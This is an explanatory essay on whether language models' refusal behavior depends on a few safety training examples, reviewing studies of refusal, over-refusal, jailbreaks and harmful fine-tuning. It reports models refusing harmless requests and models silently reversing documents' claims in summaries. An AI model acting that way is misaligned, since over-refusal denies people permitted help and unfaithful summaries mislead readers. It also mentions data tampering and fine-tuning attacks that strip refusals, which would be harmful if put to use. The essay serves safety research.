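# Is a language model's safe behavior concentrated in a few training examples?

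## What would it mean for safe behavior to rest on a few training examples?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers turn these models into chat assistants by training them further on example conversations. In a small share of these conversations, the assistant responds safely to a harmful or sensitive request, usually by declining it. These conversations are called *safety examples*, and together they make up the *safety data*. When a finished model refuses to write a scam email, the refusal comes partly from this data. Researchers are still working out how many of the examples the behavior depends on.

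A developer who knew that fifty examples produced most of a model's safe behavior could read all fifty and take care to keep them when cleaning the dataset. An auditor asking where the model's refusals came from would have a short list to inspect. An attacker with that list and access to the training data could alter only those fifty. If safe behavior depends on tens of thousands of examples, tampering is much harder, but so is tracing any single refusal to its source.

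### From raw text to a model that refuses

Training runs in stages, and the last stage uses far less data than the first. The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI has published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first stage, *pretraining*, uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, academic papers and similar sources. The model predicts each next token, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely.

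The next stage is *mid-training*, for which Olmo 3's developers chose 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The term has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase that comes between pretraining and the final stages and is intermediate in size. Olmo 3's mid-training mix includes about 1.1 billion tokens sampled from the fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, an earlier set of models from the same institute. A model can therefore train on requests with model responses well before fine-tuning, and a researcher who deletes an example from the fine-tuning set may leave similar ones in the earlier training data.

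In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model trains on requests paired with the responses its developers want. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) includes a safety example from the training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat. A human annotator wrote a user's request for a brutal roast with swearing, and a response that declines, explains why, and offers constructive feedback instead. During training the model processes the request, but only its errors in predicting the response change the weights, so it is trained to give that response to that request.

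Safety examples are a minority at this stage, though not a tiny one. Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model trained on about 2.27 million examples, roughly 4 percent of them from safety datasets. For Tülu 3, the share was about 12 percent, or 110,983 of 939,344 prompts (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024, *Tülu 3*).

*Preference tuning* then uses pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Olmo 3's reasoning models used 200,000 pairs, about 6 percent of them with prompts from safety datasets. A safety pair doesn't always contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. When Meta's annotators compared pairs of sampled responses for Llama 2-Chat, the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in only 18 percent of the safety pairs. Both were safe in 47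 percent, and neither was in 35 percent. (Meta used its pairs to train a separate scoring model, which guided further training.) The combined effect can still be obvious. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version of Llama 2-Chat wrote a plea from a robbed traveler, while the final version refused and explained that such emails are unethical and potentially illegal.

### How researchers measure refusal

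Researchers usually test safe behavior by sending the trained model a fixed list of harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. The *attack success rate* is the share it answers instead. Many lists also include *jailbreaks*, which are requests worded to get around a refusal, for example as a role-play.

A second model usually sorts the responses, since reading thousands by hand is slow. Lambert and colleagues used a classifier called WildGuard to judge, among other things, responses to 321 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark. Some responses are hard to classify because a response can decline in its first sentence and help in its third. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that when two of its authors labeled 1,200 responses themselves, their agreement on what counted as a refusal was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement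 and 0 is chance. A difference of a point or two between models is therefore weak evidence that they behave differently.

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so careful studies also measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. Touvron and colleagues give the example of a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a candy. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts.

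A model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests have to be read together. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) follows an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model through its published training stages. The model became better at telling the two kinds of request apart, as its developers intended when they included harmless requests with helpful answers in the data. Between the first and last checkpoint, its refusal of harmless requests fell from 45 to 16 percent, while its refusal of harmful requests fell only from 100 to 96 percent. On its own, the second drop looks like a loss of safety.

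### Four claims that sound alike

The statement that safety rests on a few examples can mean at least four things, and no single experiment tests them all.

It can mean that a few examples are **enough to produce the behavior**. To test this, a researcher trains a model on only a small set of safety examples and measures refusal. A set that passes is a *sufficient subset*. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training on ten examples made models almost as safe as training on 1,000, though the resulting models relied heavily on stock refusal phrases. That is a reason to check for over-refusal before calling any small set a success.

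A much stronger claim is that **removing a particular few examples destroys the behavior**, even though all the others remain. Those few would form a *necessary subset*. In the *retraining test* for this claim, the researcher removes the suspected examples from the full training set, trains again, and compares the result with a model that lost the same number of examples at random. The random comparison matters because any change to the data shifts the results a little. For one of the small models in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), random removal alone moved the success rate of one automated attack from about 48 to 52 percent.

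Claims about **estimated influence** rely on influence scores, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Researchers score the training examples against a set of test requests, then calculate what share of the total score the top-scoring examples hold. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), for example, scores the Tülu 3 data against 300 harmful prompts. If a few examples hold most of the total, the estimated influence is concentrated, but only retraining without those examples can show whether the safe behavior would disappear.

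Finally, people sometimes mean that **a few new examples, added later, can undo the behavior**. To test this, researchers briefly fine-tune the finished model on harmful examples and measure the attack success rate before and after. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the attack success rate against one model rose from 1.5 to 98.5 percent after fine-tuning on data with 500 harmful examples, then fell to zero after training on one safety example. Such a result shows how easily later training changes the weights, but not how many of the original examples the behavior depended on. A model trained on thousands of interchangeable refusals may still lose the behavior in a short later run, because the redundancy protects only against some of those examples being missing from the training data.

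### Why enough does not mean indispensable

The first two claims are the easiest to confuse, but a hypothetical case shows how they differ. Suppose a training set has 1,000 similar safety examples, each a request for help with an ordinary crime followed by a polite refusal. Suppose also that any 100 of them would be enough to make the model refuse such requests.

Suppose a model learns to refuse harmful requests from 1,000 training examples, and any 100 of them would be enough. If a researcher trains on only 100, the model refuses, so a tenth of the data is sufficient. When she deletes those 100 from the full set and trains on the other 900, the model still refuses, because the 900 contain many other sets of 100. The full 1,000 can be split into ten non-overlapping groups of 100, each sufficient on its own, so no single group is necessary. To remove the behavior by deleting examples, she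 would have to delete at least 901, leaving at most 99.

Training examples are *redundant* when many of them teach the same thing, so that no single one is necessary. A set of examples is necessary exactly when the examples outside it are not sufficient. If any 100 of 1,000 refusal examples are enough to teach refusal, a saboteur has to delete 901 of them to prevent it, and 991 if any 10 are enough. So if a model can learn refusal from a handful of examples, refusal may be harder to remove by deletion, provided the dataset holds many such examples.

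The case is simpler than any real dataset. Its refusals are interchangeable, its threshold is sharp, and extra refusals never do harm. The result changes if the refusals are not interchangeable.

Suppose we add 20 more examples to the set, all refusals of requests to track a former partner through a shared phone account. These requests sound like ordinary technical support, so the model might be unable to learn to decline them from the other 1,000 examples. In that case, deleting the 20 would leave a model that helps stalkers but otherwise behaves well, while deleting any 20 of the common refusals would have no effect. The 20 examples are a necessary subset for one kind of refusal, but not for refusal in general.

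A standard test could easily miss the loss. If five of 500 harmful test requests concern tracking a partner and the model stops refusing them, the attack success rate rises by only one percentage point. Experiments are needed to show whether refusals carry over to harms that no training example covers, but developers have long worried about this. Touvron and colleagues called safety "inherently a long-tail problem", in which the difficulty comes from a small number of very specific cases.

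Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, put the contrast into mathematical form. In their model the training data falls into groups, which they call modes. One example is enough to cover a mode, and leaving a mode uncovered costs an amount ρ. The value of adding example *i* to a set *S* that does not yet contain it is then

*g*ᵢ(*S*) = ρ if *S* holds no other example from the same mode, and 0 otherwise.

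So an example's value depends on the rest of the training set. It is worth ρ if it is the only one of its kind and nothing if a near-duplicate is present. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates this with a toy classifier, in which removing a point changes nothing unless it was the only one in its cluster.

If we apply the formula to the 1,020 refusals, treating the 1,000 common ones as one mode and the 20 rare ones as another, removing any single example has no effect. This is true even of a rare example, because the other 19 still cover its mode. A method that scores examples by removing them one at a time would therefore rate the whole safety dataset as worthless. The Shapley value instead averages an example's contribution over every order in which the examples could have been added, which in this model equals ρ divided by the size of the mode. If ρ is the same for both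 modes, each rare example scores 50 times as high as each common one. The same data therefore shows strong concentration under the Shapley value and none under one-at-a-time removal. Bai and Zhi's proof covers an idealized learner and their experiments use image classifiers, so the exact figures should not be applied to language models, but the disagreement is a good reason to check which score any claim about influence is based on.

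Adding up the individual scores does not solve the problem, because 1,020 scores of zero sum to zero even though a model trained without any of the examples would not have learned to refuse from them. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, explain that adding scores underestimates the effect of removing a whole group of similar examples. They add a correction for each pair of examples and check the result by retraining without the group.

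Real datasets seem to contain small clusters of examples with narrow effects. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a keyword search of the model's fine-tuning data that found several examples of an assistant refusing to give technical details of that phone. These examples may have caused the refusals, and deleting them and retraining the model would show whether they did.

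### Refusal is not the whole of safe behavior

Most of the research measures refusal, because refusals are easy to count. Developers also want a model to be honest and to accept human oversight, and it may learn these behaviors from different examples or in a different way.

Honesty can get worse during a training stage meant to improve behavior. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim in line with the model's beliefs and the other made the opposite claim. Every safety-trained model was less faithful when summarizing documents that contradicted its beliefs. When the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model summarized documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9 percent after supervised fine-tuning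 to 36.3 percent after preference tuning. The share that reversed the document's claim without telling the reader rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent.

Faithful summarizing is only one part of honesty, but counting refusals would have missed the change. Counting refusals also would not show whether a model would accept correction or shutdown, and neither would tracing every refusal to its source.

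## How many safety examples does it take to make a model refuse harmful requests?

A few hundred safety examples are usually enough to make a model refuse plainly worded harmful requests, and in one experiment ten were enough. In most of these studies the researchers drew the examples at random from a larger set, so their success did not depend on finding the right few hundred. But the resulting models often refuse harmless requests too, and still answer many harmful ones that are disguised.

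### From 100,000 examples to a few hundred

While developing Llama 2-Chat in 2023, Touvron and colleagues at Meta varied the amount of safety data from none to the full set of about 100,000 examples and kept the other training data fixed. With more safety data, the model's average safety score rose, its worst responses became rarer, and its helpfulness score held steady.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, used far fewer safety examples. They randomly sampled 2,000 questions from a collection of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot, and had GPT-3.5 write a safe response to each, usually a refusal. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned two of Meta's LLaMA models and a third model, Falcon, on the mixture. A few hundred examples, about 3 percent of the training data, made the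 models substantially safer without lowering their scores much on standard benchmarks. When the researchers added too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds.

More recent models behave similarly. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, sampled from the same dataset to train four base models, which had been pretrained but not trained for chat. They prepared the responses in three styles: a bare refusal, an explanation of the harm with no refusal phrase, or both. After training on 256 safety examples and 1,024 general instructions, all four models answered at most 6 percent of the harmful requests in each of two benchmarks, whichever style the examples used. After 2,048 safety examples, the highest rate was 4 percent. The rate did not fall steadily, since two of the models answered 11 and 12 percent of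 one benchmark's requests after 512 examples, but adding examples beyond the first 256 could lower it only slightly.

Kim and Kim do not report how the same models behaved with no safety examples, but they do report that Mistral's own chat version of one of them answered 69 percent of the harmful requests in one benchmark and 78 percent in the other. A chat model built on that base therefore doesn't refuse most harmful requests by default, and the 256 examples probably account for most of the difference in refusals.

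### Ten examples, and what they may have revived

The smallest number, ten examples, comes from *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. The researchers used s1.1-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Before any safety training, it responded safely to an average of 38.3 percent of the harmful requests in three benchmarks. They fine-tuned it on each of three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples, then repeated the training with ten examples sampled from each.

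The datasets differ in the reasoning that leads to a refusal. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful request with a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal. In STAR-1 the reasoning is longer and refers to written safety policies. R1-ACT includes harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and trains the model to work out what a request means and judge whether it is harmful before answering.

| Training data for s1.1-7B | Safe responses to harmful requests, full set | Same, ten examples | Harmless requests answered, full set | Same, ten examples |
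|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 99.5% | 89.3% | 49.8% | 51.8% |
| STAR-1 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 49.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-ACT | 98.4% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 43.8% |

Ten examples produced most of the safety improvement in every case, although the results were weaker on some benchmarks than on average. With ten R1-ACT examples, the model responded safely to 75.4 percent of the requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, compared with 98.1 percent with the full set. On a fourth benchmark, the smaller set sometimes worked better. The model produced harmful content for 3.1 percent of requests after training on ten STAR-1 examples and 17.1 percent after training on 1,000. The researchers report only one draw of ten from each dataset, so another ten might have given somewhat different figures.

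The ten examples may have restored refusal that the model had already learned, so this result doesn't show that ten examples can teach it from nothing. The paper lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, as a reference, and that model responded safely to 82.8 percent of the same requests. The comparison suggests that s1.1-7B is a version of it with extra training on reasoning problems. If so, the reasoning training suppressed refusal and the ten examples may have revived it, much as a single safety example did in *Safety at One Shot*. Teaching a model to refuse in the first place could take far more than ten examples.

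But revival cannot be the whole explanation. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the Qwen model responded safely only 56.8 percent of the time, while the three ten-example models did so 85.6 to 98.4 percent of the time, well above the level they were supposedly recovering. The last column of the table suggests that they scored higher because they had become quick to refuse anything that looked suspicious. Kim and Kim's base models are a better guide to how many examples a model needs when it has had no safety training, though even a base model's pretraining text may have included refusals.

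Developers of reasoning models have a practical reason to use few safety examples. Researchers trained s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 DirectRefusal examples, and its accuracy on reasoning problems dropped from 56.6 to 16.4 percent as the number of examples grew.

### When a hundred examples do nothing

In one set of experiments, however, a few hundred examples do not seem to have been enough. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, applied preference tuning to a small Qwen chat model, using between 100 and 63,094 pairs of responses. They tested it with harmful requests that also told the model not to use the usual refusal phrases. The attack success rate was 34.9 percent before this training, 34.6 percent after 100 pairs, 31.4 percent after 1,000, 19.8 percent after 10,000 and 9.9 percent after all 63,094.

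The small sets got very little training, though. At every size, the model went through the data twice, with one update to its weights for every 256 pairs, so 100 pairs produced about two updates and the full dataset nearly 500. Guan and colleagues point out that their results therefore mix the effect of more data with the effect of more training. Until someone separates the two by training on the 100 pairs for as many updates as the larger sets received, the flat start of the curve is weak evidence that small sets fail. The results do suggest that the number of examples means little unless we also know how many times the model trained on them.

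The test was also harder than a plain request because it used a trick to get the model to comply. The untreated model answered only about 6 percent of the harmful requests when asked directly, so the experiment mostly measured how well the model resisted the trick.

In the same experiments, the kind of training pair made a large difference. In 5,406 of the 63,094 pairs, one response was safe and the other unsafe. When Guan and colleagues trained only on these contrasting pairs, the attack success rate was 0.3 percent. It was 25.0 percent with a sample of 5,000 pairs from the whole dataset, and 9.9 percent with the whole dataset. They found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the rate was zero with the contrasting pairs and 12.5 percent with the full dataset.

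Training on under 9 percent of the data therefore worked better than training on all of it, and the remaining pairs seem to have diluted the effect. The effect is concentrated to some degree, but it doesn't depend on a few particular examples. A sample of 5,000 pairs should contain about 430 contrasting ones, and its result was close to the 28.8 percent that Guan and colleagues got from 500 contrasting pairs alone. There are thousands of useful pairs, and training on a smaller number of them still lowers the attack success rate.

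### Selected examples against random ones

Small sets are often the product of careful selection, and researchers then tend to credit the selection. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, chose 700 examples from a set of 40,000. They had noticed that some reasoning models appear to recognize a harmful request while reasoning about it, then answer it anyway. To measure this they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. Their probe estimated how likely the model was to refuse at each point in its reasoning. For each training example they calculated

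misalignment score = *I* − *I*′,

where *I* is the highest estimate during the reasoning and *I*′ is the estimate at the end. A high score means that the inclination to refuse was strong and then collapsed. Yin and colleagues trained on the 700 examples with the highest scores.

Two models that had been trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were much safer after training on only 700 selected examples. Their attack success rates on plain harmful requests fell from 32.0 and 31.2 percent to 5.0 and 3.0 percent, compared with 2.5 and 1.0 percent after training on the full 40,000 examples. The remaining examples made more difference on disguised requests. Both models answered 6.0 percent of these after training on the 700 examples, but 2.0 and 1.0 percent after training on the full set.

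Yin and colleagues compare their selection with two others, of about 21,600 and 5,600 examples, but not with 700 examples chosen at random. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the examples they selected by score were unusually valuable or whether almost any 700 would have worked. The results with random samples described above make the second possibility plausible.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, did include random samples, drawing 2,400 examples from each of three existing datasets: two versions of a safety dataset called TRIDENT, with 19,000 and 26,000 examples, and WildJailbreak's training data, with 262,000. They fine-tuned two models on every sample and every full dataset, with the same settings throughout. One was a Llama 3.1 base model that had trained on general instructions but no safety data, and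 the other was a Qwen3.5 base model.

The table shows the average share of harmful requests each model answered across six test sets, and the average share of harmless requests it refused across five. The last row is LIS, Li and colleagues' own dataset of 1,200 selected safety examples and 1,200 harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training data | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen: harmful answered | Qwen: harmless refused |
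|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 3.1% | 47.8% | 4.2% | 35.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% | 3.9% | 37.4% |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |
| LIS, 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |

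For TRIDENT, the extra 17,000 to 24,000 examples in the full sets added very little. The random samples came within 2.4 percentage points of the full sets in all four comparisons, and within 0.6 points in three of them, even though two passes through the full sets meant eight to eleven times as many weight updates.

With WildJailbreak, the effect of using more examples depended on the model. The Qwen model did equally well with 2,400 examples and with 262,000. The Llama model did clearly better with the full set, especially on the disguised requests in one benchmark, where its attack success rate was 14.9 percent, compared with 33.1 percent for the smaller set. This may be partly because WildJailbreak includes many harmless requests with helpful answers, so a random 2,400 examples from it contain fewer refusals than a random 2,400 from TRIDENT. Li and colleagues give no figures for the two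 models before safety training. The Qwen model may already have refused many harmful requests, which would make any small set look effective.

They also tested whether choosing examples deliberately works better than choosing them at random. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activations into many features, some of which respond to recognizable topics such as biological weapons. The method picks examples that together activate as many safety-related features as possible, with a correction to avoid favoring long requests. With 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core, the Llama model had an average attack success rate of 8.9 percent using the selected set, compared with 13.1 percent using a random set.

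Two other results make that advantage less impressive. Li and colleagues also assembled a deliberately poor set, chosen to activate as few safety features as possible, and its average was 13.2 percent, almost the same as for random examples. They also ran this comparison with a learning rate (the size of each weight update) ten times lower than in their main experiments, partly because this setting "clearly highlights the differences in the data". In the main experiments, 2,400 selected safety examples led to an average of 2.1 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the random 2,400 from TRIDENT-Edge. Selection seems to help when training is light, but to matter very little for average refusal when training is more thorough.

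### Why success with random samples points to redundancy

Both models learned to refuse almost as well from a random 2,400 of TRIDENT-Core's 26,000 examples as from the full set. The sample was about 9 percent of the full set, so if refusal had depended on 50 special examples, it would have contained four or five of them on average. A model that needed even half of the 50 would have failed to learn refusal from it.

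The same reasoning applies to a single crucial example. If each version of TRIDENT had one, the chance that both random samples included it would be about 1 percent. Bianchi and colleagues also got their results from random samples, as did Kim and Kim, so luck is even less likely to explain the findings.

There could still be, say, 50 special examples, any four of which would be enough. In that case the special examples would be redundant, and a developer could lose most of them without noticing. The same goes for the contrasting preference pairs, which matter a great deal as a group, although no particular pair seems to matter much.

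TRIDENT-Core therefore resembles the hypothetical set of 1,000 similar refusals. It has enough examples for ten separate random groups of 2,400. If a typical group is enough to produce refusal, no single group of that size is likely to be necessary for refusal in general.

The success of a selected subset doesn't show whether the selection mattered. The 700 examples that Yin and colleagues chose may have worked because they were special, in which case the other 39,300 could be much less useful, or because almost any examples in the dataset would work. Training on the other 39,300, or on several random sets of 700, would help decide between these explanations.

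### Small sets and harmless requests

The most obvious drawback of training on a few refusals is that the model also refuses harmless requests. Before its safety training, s1.1-7B answered all of the harmless requests in XSTest, which contain alarming words. After training on ten examples, it answered between 30.2 and 51.8 percent of them, depending on the dataset, so it had not learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones very well.

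Training on more examples of the same kind does not stop the model from refusing harmless requests. With the full DirectRefusal and STAR-1 sets, it still answered only about half of them. With the full R1-ACT set, it answered 81.2 percent, probably because that set includes harmless requests as well as harmful ones. With the ten examples drawn from R1-ACT, which were all harmful requests, it answered 43.8 percent.

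Kim and Kim found that adding refusals can make a model reject more harmless requests while barely improving its safety. Their Llama model answered 48 percent of XSTest's harmless requests after 256 bare refusals and 16 percent after 2,048, while its attack success rate on plain harmful requests fell by only two percentage points. But when the responses explained the harm and left out phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", the model answered 71 percent of the harmless requests after 256 examples and 70 percent after 2,048.

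In another experiment, Kim and Kim began with 256 responses that contained only explanations, then added a refusal phrase to the roughly 51 whose requests included a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that the Llama model answered dropped from 88 to 72 percent, while its answers to harmless questions about drugs did not change. Adding refusal phrases to requests about any of the other four words also made the model answer fewer questions about money. Still, about 51 examples were enough to make a model answer fewer questions about one word, which is much closer to the popular idea of a few influential examples than the results on refusal in general are.

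Including harmless requests with helpful answers in the training data has worked best for reducing over-refusal. When Li and colleagues trained their Llama model on 2,400 selected safety examples, it refused 56.5 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful. When they trained it on LIS, a set of the same size in which half the requests are harmless, it refused 27.7 percent. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2.1 to 4.4 percent, a small increase compared with the drop in over-refusal. In a smaller trial, they kept 1,200 safety examples and added harmless ones. On test requests built in the same way as the training data, over-refusal fell from 12.0 percent with no harmless examples to 4.0 percent with 600 and 1.4 percent with 1,200.

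Safety training doesn't always cause over-refusal, and some models seem less prone to it than others. After training on the 5,406 contrasting pairs, Guan and colleagues' smallest model refused 69.2 percent of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 47.6 percent. The rate rose only from 3.2 to 5.2 percent in their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and fell slightly in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A developer would have to measure over-refusal in each model, because the number of safety examples alone doesn't predict it.

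### Disguised requests

Plainly harmful requests are an easy test of safety. After training on 256 safety examples, Kim and Kim's Llama and Mistral models answered at most 6 percent of them. On four benchmarks of jailbreaks and other varied harmful requests, the same models' average attack success rates ranged from 15 to 27 percent.

Training on many ordinary refusals does not make a model refuse disguised requests as reliably as plain ones. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to refuse, using a set built from more than 10,000 harmful requests. Before training, the models had answered 32.5 to 46.7 percent of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. Afterward they answered 12.7 to 23.3 percent of them, which was still at least ten times their rate of 0.7 to 1.6 percent for the plain requests in StrongREJECT.

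A different choice of examples helped much more. Shi and colleagues looked for the disguises that most often got each model to comply and collected 1,500 requests that used them. They then trained the models to reason about such requests before responding, and the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell to between 3.4 and 6.9 percent. The reasoning accounts for part of the drop, but the choice of examples also mattered, since the models were less safe when the researchers kept the reasoning but chose the requests for this stage at random.

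Nearly any set of a few hundred refusals is enough for plain requests, but for disguised ones it helps to find the examples a model gets wrong. This is consistent with the idea that refusals are interchangeable only for requests they resemble. It doesn't show that any one of the 1,500 examples was necessary, since many used the same tricks.

### Kinds of harm that the examples leave out

A small set cannot cover every kind of harm, so it matters whether refusal carries over from one kind to another. Guan and colleagues tested this by training on pairs from one area and measuring refusal in another. Their smallest model answered 45.3 percent of requests about physical harm when it was again instructed not to refuse in the usual words. Training on 1,500 pairs about physical harm cut this to 30.2 percent, and training on 1,500 pairs about insults, manipulation and discrimination cut it to 32.0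 percent. Training on 787 pairs about cybercrime cut it only to 40.0 percent, though that set was about half the size.

Refusal therefore generalizes, at least between broad categories of harm. It is less clear whether it extends to rare harms. Li and colleagues estimate that 1,200 random examples activate 70.8 percent of the safety-related features they identified, while 1,200 selected examples activate 91.7 percent. A random sample of that size may therefore contain no examples for nearly three in ten of these features.

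That gap barely affected the average scores when Li and colleagues trained on 2,400 examples at their usual settings. The models may have refused the uncovered harms anyway because they had learned a general habit of refusing, or the benchmarks may contain too few requests of those kinds for a failure to noticeably change the average. We can't tell which from the averages, and Li and colleagues warn that a set as small as LIS may leave "certain extreme scenarios" without enough examples. None of these experiments measured a rare harm separately while varying the number of safety examples. We therefore do not know whether 256 general refusals are enough to make a model refuse something like the request to track a former partner through a shared phone account, or whether it would need examples of that particular request.

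## Do the safety examples teach refusal, or bring out what the model already learned?

The safety examples probably do both. Earlier training seems to give a model most of what it needs to recognize a harmful request, and several models refuse about half of such requests before any safety fine-tuning. The safety examples raise that rate and also affect which harmless requests the model refuses by mistake.

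### What each explanation predicts

Small sets of safety examples may work because a model has already learned to recognize harmful requests during pretraining, and the examples only activate a way of responding. This is the *latent-knowledge* explanation. The alternative is that refusal is a new behavior, which the model learns quickly because the safety examples all pair similar requests with similar responses.

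If safety examples bring out what the model already learned, a base model should already refuse some harmful requests, and training it as an assistant without any safety examples should make it refuse more of them. If safety examples teach refusal as a new habit, base models should rarely refuse, and general assistant training should not make them refuse more. In that case, the model should also copy accidental features of its safety examples, such as their wording.

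The explanations also differ about which data the behavior depends on. If refusal is a habit learned in fine-tuning, a researcher can study it by removing fine-tuning examples. If refusal instead relies on latent knowledge, that knowledge would come from a vast number of pretraining documents that mention crimes, laws, injuries and arguments about right and wrong. Removing fine-tuning examples would not remove those documents, so counting the fine-tuning examples that are enough to produce refusal would greatly understate how much data it depends on.

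### From LIMA to latent safety knowledge

The latent-knowledge explanation grew out of a broader claim about fine-tuning. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small dataset should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Training on 1,000 varied prompts with responses in a consistent style was enough to make a model follow instructions well.

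Critics replied that a small dataset can work even if the hypothesis is wrong. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that success with small datasets shows only that superficial methods work to some degree. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), as summarized in *EvoLM* (2025), found that performance kept improving with more fine-tuning examples, which is hard to explain if the examples only select a format. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), good enough demonstrations may also give a model behaviors it would never have produced on its own.

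Part of the dispute is about vague words such as "knowledge". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measurement. For a task *T* and a model with weights θ, they define complexity as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a target score δ:

*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*, θ) ≥ δ }

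The program *P* has to contain any fine-tuning data or extra weights it uses. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs for mathematics, translation and instruction following. Some programs of only 151 kilobytes worked well. But with models that had only been pretrained, the best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training made these far shorter.

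None of the three tasks is refusal, but the result fits the suggestion that ten examples were enough for s1.1-7B because earlier post-training had prepared it.

The safety version of the hypothesis appeared in *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied reasoning models that comply with most harmful requests. These models could judge whether each of 100 requests was harmful about as well as ordinary chat models could, so the researchers concluded that the safety knowledge was present but inactive. They tested this by telling the models to judge whether a request was harmful before responding to it. With no further training, average compliance fell from 80.2 to 54.6 percent in one DeepSeek-R1 model and from 82.7 to 51.0 percent in another. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* interprets its ten-example result in the same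 way.

A drop of that size without further training is good evidence that the models could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But they still complied with more than half of the harmful requests, so recognizing harm did not reliably lead to refusal. The models had also been fine-tuned before the experiment, so they may have learned the distinction then rather than in pretraining.

A model can still recognize harmful requests even after training that makes it stop refusing most of them. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three code-writing models on harmful examples until they complied with most harmful requests. It then trained new probes on each model's activations to separate 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones. In the later layers, the probes scored above 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Because the probes were new, their scores show that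 the information was still there, but the models may no longer have been using it in the same way.

### Models that refuse before safety fine-tuning

Base models provide a more direct test. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to their chat versions. The base models refused 48 percent of them on average, and the chat models refused 90 percent. Both groups refused about 3 percent of harmless requests.

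However, two of the three base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may contain a lot of chatbot output, including ChatGPT's refusals. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests. But its refusals were shorter and blunter than those of its chat version, and it sometimes just repeated the instruction. A further test, reported in the discussion below the post, found that Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, had a refusal rate of only 13 percent.

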